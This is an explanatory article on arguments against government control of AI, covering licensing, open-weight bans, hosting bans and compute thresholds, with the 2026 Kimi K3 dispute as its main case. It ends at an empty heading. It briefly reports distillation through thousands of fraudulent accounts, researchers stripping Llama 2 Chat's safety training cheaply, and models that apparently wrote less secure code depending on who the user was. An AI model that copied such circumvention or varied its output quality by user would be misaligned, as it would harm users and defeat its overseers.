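# Arguments against government control of AI, and the claim that regulation cannot contain it

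## What the objections are and what they object to

Governments can control advanced artificial intelligence by requiring companies to get a permit before training a large model, forbidding the publication of certain models, restricting the sale of the chips needed for training, or signing treaties that commit other governments to the same rules. Critics argue that control cannot work, because the knowledge, the hardware and the finished models spread too easily, or that it would do more harm than the AI it restrains. Many argue both. The dispute took its present form in 2023, when OpenAI and others proposed licences for developers of the most powerful models. It intensified again in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American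 systems at a fraction of the cost.

### The terms

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Its developer starts with more or less random numbers, runs text through them, and adjusts them slightly after each wrong prediction. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model, and the file is as easy to copy as any other. Jeremy Howard based much of his case against licensing on this fact in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

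The developer of a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send in text and get text back, and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests or cut customers off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. A hospital can then run the model on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone. A criminal can also secretly retrain it to stop refusing requests. The best-known open-weight models are Chinese. Developers who want a model they can modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Fully open-source models are rarer because their developers must also release the training data and code.

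Some laws and proposals impose a legal duty once a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, passes a threshold. In their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its training took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days, which they priced at under a million dollars. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run used no more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is at least sixteen times that, so it would not have covered Falcon.

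Distillation is a cheaper way to build a good model. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Developers routinely do this with models they own or have permission to use. It becomes politically contentious when the strong model belongs to a competitor that hasn't agreed to it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued in July 2026 that distillation lets Chinese firms build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.

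Licensing means that nobody may train or release certain models without the government's prior permission. For example, a company planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP would have to apply for a permit, show a regulator its security arrangements and test plans, and wait for approval. Starting without the permit would be an offence even if the model never hurt anyone. Use-based regulation doesn't restrict building models but sets rules for what people do with them, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays. Some measures fall in between. A requirement to test a model and publish the results is not a licence, but it effectively becomes one if the model must pass the tests before release.

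Critics often call restrictions on access to AI "nonproliferation", a term from arms control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the term for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open weights.

### Infeasible or undesirable

The objection that government control of AI cannot work needs different evidence from the objection that it would do harm even if it worked. The first depends on engineering and economics, such as how many chips a training run takes, who owns them, and whether an inspector could detect the run. The second depends on politics and markets, such as who would hold the permits and what they would do with that position. Narayanan and Kapoor put the two claims under separate headings in 2023. Howard combined them, calling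 the proposals likely to be "ineffective or counterproductive".

The two claims are hard to reconcile in their strongest forms. If anyone can evade a licensing rule, the number of developers stays about the same, and a rule too weak to stop anyone is unlikely to create a tyranny. If the rule does shut out all but a handful of firms, it is working at least in part, and the critic has to give up part of the claim that regulation cannot contain AI.

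Critics can still hold both claims by arguing that a mild version of a control fails and a version strict enough to succeed is intolerable. Howard, for example, argues that because people could pool ordinary gaming computers over the internet to train a model, only surveillance of every computer would enforce a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect enforcement to grow "increasingly draconian" as training gets cheaper. This is a serious argument, but it depends on there being no useful version in between. Critics have to show that for each measure separately, because it may be true of a worldwide ban on large training runs but false of a rule about chip sales.

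A rule can also be both useless and harmful if law-abiding firms comply with it and criminals ignore it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who does not oppose regulation in general, makes this point about a proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He argues that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would not reduce the danger but would protect American AI companies from competition. The harm in his example is a narrower choice of products, which is very different from the concentration of power that Howard fears.

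Critics can also object that regulation would do harm without claiming that it would fail. The US government could probably stop most American companies from publishing model weights, since they have offices, bank accounts and lawyers. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, still opposes such a restriction, arguing that the damage to innovation and liberty would outweigh the security risk of open models.

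How much harm a control does depends on its form. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an intervention needs more justification the more it rests on predicted instead of demonstrated harm, the more it burdens people other than the wrongdoer, and the more it bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. By this standard, they consider American export controls on chips modest and voluntary testing before release fairly mild. They object to licences for new models and restrictions on open weights, not to all government control.

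### What a control is for

Whether a control on AI works depends on its aim. A government may have at least four aims. It may want to prevent a capability from existing anywhere, delay its spread, only keep a product out of lawful commerce, or make someone answerable when harm occurs. If AI cannot be contained, a government cannot achieve the first aim, but it may still achieve the others.

A single developer beyond the rule's reach can undo prevention, and if that developer publishes the weights, everybody has them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models against restrictions, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors could guard a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and some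 military confrontation. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Amodei thinks chips are one, because China makes too few of its own to overtake the United States without American supplies. Joe Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) takes the middle position that developers lose control when they publish the weights, but export controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints.

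The critics accept that regulation might still delay the spread of AI capabilities. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that licensing might gain "a few years" at most. By 2026 they put the gain from nonproliferation at a few months, arguing that publicly available models trail the frontier (the most capable models at the time) by no more than that. They also grant that early access to a new capability can give defenders time to prepare. The disagreement about delay is therefore over how long it would last, what its drawbacks are, and whether anyone would use the time.

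Keeping a product out of lawful commerce is easier than either. Banks and hospitals obey the law, so a banned file can be absent from all of them even if a thousand websites still offer it. The Manhattan Institute points out that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can host Chinese open-weight models for paying customers, and a government could act against those hosts immediately. This would do little to stop a terrorist, but it might satisfy a government worried about ordinary customers. The institute gives a reason for that worry, citing tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

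Answerability depends least on containment. A court can hold a hospital liable for a bad diagnosis wherever the model came from, and many opponents of licensing favour this kind of rule. Openness weakens answerability when a victim cannot find out who modified a model and so may have nobody to sue. The signatories of the Nvidia letter admit that modified versions of a published model are difficult to trace. Liability also applies only after the harm, and no defendant could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

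### How much a leaky control is worth

A toy calculation shows why a control that stops only some people may still matter. Suppose that n actors each have a model capable of causing some disaster, and that each independently causes one with probability p in a given year. Each actor gets through the year without a disaster with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The yearly risk of at least one disaster is therefore

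1 − (1 − p)^n

Let p, the chance that any one actor causes the harm in a given year, be 0.0001. With 1,000 actors, the total risk is about 9.5% a year, or 63% over ten years. With 50 actors, it is about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years. A control that reduced the number of actors from 1,000 to 50 would have failed to stop 50 dangerous actors, and critics could fairly call it leaky, but it would have removed about 95% of the yearly risk. These inputs are invented, but in real cases too, while the total risk is small, it is close to p times the number of actors, so each actor kept out lowers it.

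The objector answers that n grows back. Training costs keep falling, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the actors able to afford a given capability will in time become too many to police. If the number of actors starts at 50 and doubles every year, it reaches 800 in the fifth year and 1,600 in the sixth, so the control no longer keeps it below 1,000. Even so, the chance of at least one disaster over those first five years is about 14%, against 39% if there had been 1,000 actors throughout. Whether that reduction justifies the control depends on the control's drawbacks and on what happened to p in the meantime. The critics' preferred remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It can lower p by making an attempt less likely to succeed, and it can make the disasters that do occur smaller. Halving p roughly halves the risk however many actors there are.

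The assumption that all actors are alike should be questioned more often. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 are reckless, with a yearly probability of 0.009 each, and the other 990 are careful, with 0.00001 each. The total risk is again about 9.5%. If a licensing rule excluded every careful actor and none of the reckless ones, the risk would fall only to 8.6%. This is why it matters that, as critics say, malicious actors can simply ignore a licensing requirement. Defenders of control can reply that reckless actors seldom train frontier models themselves and instead use what careful actors publish or fail to guard, so a rule that binds only careful actors may still determine what reckless ones can get.

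### Who objects, and what they want instead

Among open-source developers, Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wants rules on high-risk uses, liability for those who misuse a model, and compulsory disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. The Cato Institute, a market-liberal group, wants the government to let open and closed models compete without favouring either. Narayanan and Kapoor, the most prominent academic critics of licensing, want public investment in resilience, including better screening of synthetic-biology orders and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. Among chip and cloud executives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made his first post on X to share the July letter, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter's signatories ask for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and targeted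 law against theft from closed models. The current US administration wants regulation by sector and use. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios (2026), said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

These groups share a conclusion but differ in their interests and in the rules they want. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains when more people run their own. Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, although they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. It also opposes a ban on open weights, but it wants tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Manhattan Institute argues from competition, much as Cato does,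 but wants independent evaluators to assess a model's risks before its weights are released. It also proposes giving laboratories antitrust protection to cooperate on security if they publish capable models on a schedule.

The administration's own position is mixed. It has weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories over alleged distillation, but President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a system of early government access to new models that the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* describes as voluntary. The order's text, reproduced in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, rules out reading it as a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. On September 29 the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits,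 which is also voluntary, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). By then the president will face a Congress in which Democrats hold both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new majority is eager to act on AI but has not settled how.

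## Whether a published model can be withdrawn or banned

Critics who say that governments cannot contain AI have their strongest case once a developer has published a model. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and the developer cannot recall copies that strangers hold. Each holder runs the model on their own machine and can remove its safeguards. If all this is right, a government that objects to a model after its publication is too late to contain it.

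### Copies and recalls

Even the biggest models are easy to copy. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), so it fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about a day and a half over a household line of 100 megabits per second. Anyone who has downloaded it can pass on identical copies.

The signatories of the Nvidia letter accept that nobody can recall copies of a released model. Amodei agrees, writing in Anthropic's July statement on open models that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". A developer can delete its own upload, and Hugging Face, a site where many people download open models, can take down the page, but the copies on other people's drives remain. Amodei considers safeguards very difficult to apply to open weights, but he points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular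 training strategies" that might make open models safer. He presents this research as promising, but no government could rely on it yet.

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can switch the model off the same day. It can't do this once the weights are published, so it has to judge the danger beforehand. Suppose a company sees a 2% chance that its new model would cause a net harm of $50 billion, and a year of tests would settle whether the danger is real. Otherwise, publication would bring users $500 million in benefits each year. Publishing at once carries an expected harm of $1 billion, while waiting a year costs about $500 million in lost benefits, so the company should wait. If the chance of harm is only 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $250 million and the company should publish at once.

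A common reply is that somebody else will publish something similar anyway. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a competitor does so immediately. Waiting would then prevent the harm in only 40% of cases, so its value falls from $1 billion to $400 million. The cost of waiting also falls, from $500 million to $200 million, because users get the benefits from the competitor's model if it is published. Waiting is still better for society, but by a smaller margin. The competitor may well change which choice is better for the laboratory, which loses customers by waiting. The example also assumes that a year of tests would find the danger, which many critics of regulation doubt.

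### Who can run the file

A copy is useless without a machine that can run it. To answer at a usable speed, the machine has to hold all the weights in fast memory. The memory required, in bytes, is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bits each one takes up and divided by eight. For a model with 7 billion parameters at an assumed 4 bits each, that comes to

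7 × 10^9 × 4 / 8 = 3.5 × 10^9 bytes

or 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has room for. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four hundred times as many, and at 4 bits each they need about 1.4 terabytes. Data centres run AI on specialised chips called accelerators, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. It would take eighteen of them to hold K3's weights, with almost nothing to spare.

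K3's design saves computation but not memory. Nearly every layer contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and the model selects only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to *Kimi K3*, developer Moonshot AI's own description of the model, each token uses 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

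In practice K3 needs more than eighteen accelerators. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. It exceeds 1.4 terabytes because it mixes 4-bit with 16-bit numbers, according to a user's post on Hugging Face. The larger size raises the minimum to twenty accelerators, not counting memory for the text the model is processing. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a widely used program, lists a minimum of eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving large numbers of customers, according to Northflank (2026).

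Renting such hardware is easy. Hyperstack had K3 answering questions on July 28, one day after Moonshot published the weights. It used 32 older H100 chips, which the official instructions don't list as suitable, at $64 an hour. Runpod, another cloud company, quotes about $72 an hour for a machine with eight B300 chips. A week at these rates costs $11,000 to $12,000. Few hobbyists would pay that for long, but a criminal gang could, so price alone is a weak barrier. It matters more to a government that most people who want to run K3 need the cooperation of a company that owns a data centre, has a registered address and keeps records of who paid.

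How much this helps depends on which country the company is in and how carefully it checks its customers. Checking is hard even for a firm with strong reasons to do it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A gang that wanted a few dozen accelerators for a week would need only one fraudulent account.

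The dependence on data centres also weakens as developers get more ability out of fewer parameters. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, these take up 375 gigabytes and would fit on five accelerators. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports the company's claim that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.AI has an interest in that claim, but even if it is only half true, a rule based on the size of today's best models will miss more and more smaller models with the same abilities.

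### A ban on hosting

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes about AI, suggests that a ban could work without stopping downloads if it stopped companies from hosting and using the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that even criminals might struggle to use a banned model. They would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The article compares the ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce even though criminals ignore them.

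For K3, this is mostly right about servers but overstated about downloads. Moonshot's page for the model links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese download site that an American ban would not bind.

Moonshot's licence would make a hosting ban easier. The licence for its earlier K2 model added only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. K3's licence goes much further, as Willison points out. A business that sells access to models, and whose group has earned more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American host therefore needs a contract with a Chinese company, and the US Treasury could use sanctions to forbid that contract without restricting the model file itself.

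A hosting ban works on models too large to run on a laptop and on companies that obey the law. It would do very little about the 3.5-gigabyte model, and it would not stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. Whether those gaps defeat the ban's purpose depends on which danger the government wants to prevent, and in July 2026 people in Washington were worried about different dangers.

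### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 as an online service and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Before then, people were already arguing about the spread of the weights. They took it seriously because of the model's results. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, reported in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that K3 came third on a widely used index of model performance, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

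On July 20 Axios reported signs that the administration might ban the most capable Chinese models. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, relayed the report in the Chinese state-run Global Times, along with predictions from Chinese experts that a ban would backfire. The plans predated K3. Lambert quotes Axios's list of measures officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. It also circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using them. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

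The last two are milder versions of Mollick's ban, since they restrict companies and not the file itself. The Entity List would probably have done less than the officials hoped. Stout, who writes on law and economics, points out that a listing restricts exports to the company, and that an American who downloads a public file from that company isn't exporting anything to it. He therefore disagrees with Axios's source, who believed that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

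On July 22, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. According to Stout's account of the charge, Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government could impose sanctions and Entity List designations where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft.

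Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture. Lambert thought that distillation from closed American models had contributed relatively little, if anything. A November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, makes a minor role harder to believe. Its sources said that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, and that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta for training data. Anthropic, which is not neutral, said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. None of this establishes how much of K3 came from Fable.

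The charge also had little to do with open weights. If Moonshot copied Fable's abilities, it did so through the service Anthropic sells, and it could have kept the resulting model closed. Stout calls this a security failure at Anthropic's own service. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the outlet's technology editor argues that a country can't stop software at the border and has to harden its own defences. Physical goods are easier to stop because customs officers can find them in a shipping container. During the same dispute, the White House banned Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots, as The Week's *AI* notes.

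The industry responded on July 24 with the Nvidia letter. Twenty-five organisations signed at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. The number roughly doubled within a day and reached 77 by the following Tuesday, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Amazon did not sign. The letter warns that early restrictions on open models would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also warns of retaliation and cites the example of electric cars, blaming tariffs on Chinese imports for higher prices in the United States.

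A separate coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping open models from spreading. Both claims can be true, but only of different groups. The startups would suffer because they would have to stop using K3, so the restrictions would work on them, but not on users abroad or Americans willing to break the law.

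Amodei worries about people whom a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would miss. He fears that attackers will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and fears even more that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. The ban would not affect such a model. As he says, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, but an attacker who wants to run K3 may well be a customer of one. His point is a strong argument against banning use by businesses, but a weaker one against requiring cloud companies to find out who is running the largest models and for what purpose.

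### Ball and Stout

On July 17, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, posted the most quoted comments on K3, and onusoz (2026) reproduced them in full. Ball called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and suspected that some enthusiasts like them for that reason. He compared their strategy to that of the hill peoples in James Scott's history *The Art of Not Being Governed*, who lived where states could not easily reach them.

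In the same post, Ball expected the administration to create legal uncertainty around Chinese open models without banning them. Federal agencies would issue warnings that needed little evidence, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, and banks and other regulated companies would stop using the models as a precaution. He advised against frightening the big cloud companies so much that they stopped offering Chinese models, since startups would then turn to less reputable hosts. This is consistent with his calling the models ungovernable if he meant the files themselves, since the government can still easily control whether a federally supervised bank uses them.

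A vague warning backed by little evidence is effective but unattractive. It gives the companies it harms much less to challenge in court than a published ban, which has to give reasons. Stout objects that such a warning would be protectionism without the usual burden of proof, because a government that accuses a foreign competitor of dumping (selling below cost to damage a domestic industry) normally has to show underpricing and injury. He also doubts that dumping is a plausible charge here. A company that dumps usually hopes to raise prices after its competitors have gone, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could do that with a model it has given away.

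Ball also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. If customers can get a nearly equivalent model for free, closed laboratories earn less on each sale, so they have less to reinvest and look less valuable to investors. They then build fewer data centres and train fewer large models. He expected this to end with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism".

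Stout answers that when one layer of an industry becomes cheap, investment usually moves to another. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, and companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. Private developers have supplied open-source software for decades without the state taking over. He also argues that Ball's position contradicts itself. If the best closed models remain much more valuable than free ones, customers will keep paying for them and investment will continue, while any customers who switch will have decided that the difference wasn't worth the price.

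Lambert agrees with Ball that open models will reduce the money available for the largest training runs, but like Stout, he doesn't regret it. He also expects open models to speed up the use of AI in ordinary businesses, and he welcomes both effects because they give society more time to prepare. Stout's example of Linux is less reassuring than it looks, since an operating system never needed billions of dollars of new computing equipment for each version. But Ball's conclusion doesn't support restricting open models for safety, because if they slow progress at the frontier, a government worried about that progress has one more reason not to restrict them.

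Stout proposes regulating the companies that provide access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. This addresses distillation well, since an American laboratory runs the service the copier exploits. It only partly addresses misuse of a model that has already been downloaded, because someone with their own accelerators doesn't need a provider. Most users of a model as large as K3 do go through a provider, however, so Stout, who opposes banning open models, recommends control at the same point as the people who want to ban them.

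### What the government did afterwards

Despite the threats, Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after the launch and five days after Bessent's warning. Willison reported that OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to different hosts, was already offering the model from seven providers that day. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for a million tokens of input and $15 for a million tokens of output. One would expect this from the copying argument. It did not test Mollick's version, because the government had not restricted the hosts.

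In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the US administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By July 24 Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be added to the list. The Business Times' report of November 26 describes American pressure on Moonshot at length but mentions neither a listing for the company nor a ban on its models.

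The government did restrict chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to large amounts of advanced computing power now needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, over twenty times the 32 on which Hyperstack ran K3. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run K3, and companies from most other countries can rent as many as they like, but the rule makes it harder to train K3's successors. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Commerce also put the data-centre company Megaspeed on the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China.

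The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had introduced an American export control on advanced model weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The repeal changed little in practice, because the department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. But the United States formally gave up a control on weights in the same document that extended its controls on chips.

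### Control at the source

Between July 16 and July 27, the Chinese government could have told Moonshot not to release K3's weights. Ball was surprised that it didn't, and attributed this mostly to a failure to take advanced AI seriously. President Xi Jinping had publicly committed China to open-source AI in the week of the launch, and Lambert instead inferred that Beijing saw no serious danger in current models. But Uren had already reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export limits that would cover open weights.

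On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export restrictions, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights of certain large models, or unpublished parts such as source code and training methods. The rule would cover models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten on measures that include performance, usage and safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, limited to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public order.

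The FLOP threshold would have covered no models in October. ChinaTalk gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese models with the most training compute, which is a fifth of the limit. The parameter threshold would have covered four models, including K3. A developer can avoid it by building a smaller model, and Z.AI's claims for GLM-5.4 suggest that a smaller model can perform nearly as well. The top-ten test would still cover a small model that ranked high enough. But this test is the vaguest of the three, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count and the rankings often disagree.

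The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the published weights of K3 can still circulate freely even though the model is over the size limit. A rule without this exemption would be unenforceable. But the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk notes, so the rule may speed up releases in the short run.

Beijing may also allow most future releases. The Commerce Ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. It said the controls were needed because non-state actors might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, a concern close to Amodei's. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the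 controls exclude websites, apps and other online services, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through them. If Beijing did refuse a licence for a model's weights, foreign customers would have to rent access to what they can now download and keep.

Moonshot has moved some way in that direction on its own initiative, with a licence that requires large hosts to get its permission. But Alibaba, which used to keep its largest models closed, announced open weights in July for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Ball thinks Chinese companies publish partly because few people would pay for a model that isn't the best available. If he is right, they will have less reason to publish as they catch up, whatever their government decides.

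The copying argument is much weaker against control before publication than against a ban afterwards. It even supports such control, because more checking is warranted in advance when nobody can undo a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release on this basis. Developers would share more capable models under suitable conditions once they had shown the models to be safe, and hold them back where there was a credible threat of misuse. Amodei's mandatory tests would also take place before release. He admits that they would have to be worldwide to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part.

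The public consultation on the Chinese draft ran until November 15. Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies from October 16 until the revised list takes effect, a requirement for which ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. One of Reuters' sources estimated that the American chip rule could delay Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, to the middle of 2027. If the final list keeps the two-trillion threshold and K4 is as large as K3, Moonshot will need a licence from the Chinese government to publish the weights.

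## Whether limits on computing power can hold

Nobody can recall a published model, but training a new one takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can count chips or stop their sale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for controlling AI through hardware, and many later proposals rely on that case. Critics reply that the barrier is temporary, because training a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year.

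### Why chips

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power, or compute, with the other things a developer needs, chiefly data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method for almost nothing, but a chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can refuse to let others use it. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they take tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that may draw more than 100 megawatts. Only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Compute is also easy to measure, because an inspector can count the chips and look up their speed.

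Very few companies make these chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre processors when the paper came out. A government with influence over those three companies can affect who trains large models almost anywhere.

The paper doesn't claim that compute controls would catch every dangerous model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needs. A 2023 US executive order therefore set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models. Compute controls also can't stop people from altering a finished model. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat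 with one chip and $200.

Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware from regulation of computing power, partly because they take seriously the privacy concerns that Howard and others have raised. Regulators would then not need to monitor people's gaming computers, as long as the training runs they are concerned about still require a data centre.

### What a threshold counts

As with Falcon, training compute can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 3,200 H100s running for 90 days perform about 10^25 operations, and 32,000 perform about 10^26. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charged for H100s in July, the smaller run would cost about $14 million and the larger one about $140 million.

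The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training, and the thresholds only determine which developers have the extra duties.

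The EU sets its threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, which has become a poor guide to what the model can do. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4, a 2023 model trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), is above the EU's threshold and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025, scores 146 but falls below the threshold because its training used only about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

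Models of the same age can differ just as much in the compute behind similar scores. Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B both came out in July 2025 and score within two points of each other, yet Epoch estimates that Grok took a hundred times as much compute. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, a regulator who knew only their compute totals would have badly misjudged how similar the two models were.

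Models also give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, and none of this computation counts towards the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's rule, the revoked American executive order and British practice, finds that all three cover only training, and concludes that a threshold is useful as a first screen but is not enough on its own. Regulators also have to trust developers' own figures. Ansari notes in the paper on hardware that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on these figures with no independent technical check.

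A fixed threshold for training compute goes out of date for two reasons. The largest training runs have roughly doubled in size every six months, so more and more companies exceed the threshold. One proposal would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations to limit how many companies it covers. But algorithms are also improving, so each year developers can train more capable models without reaching the threshold, and raising it would exempt more of those models.

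### How fast the cost falls

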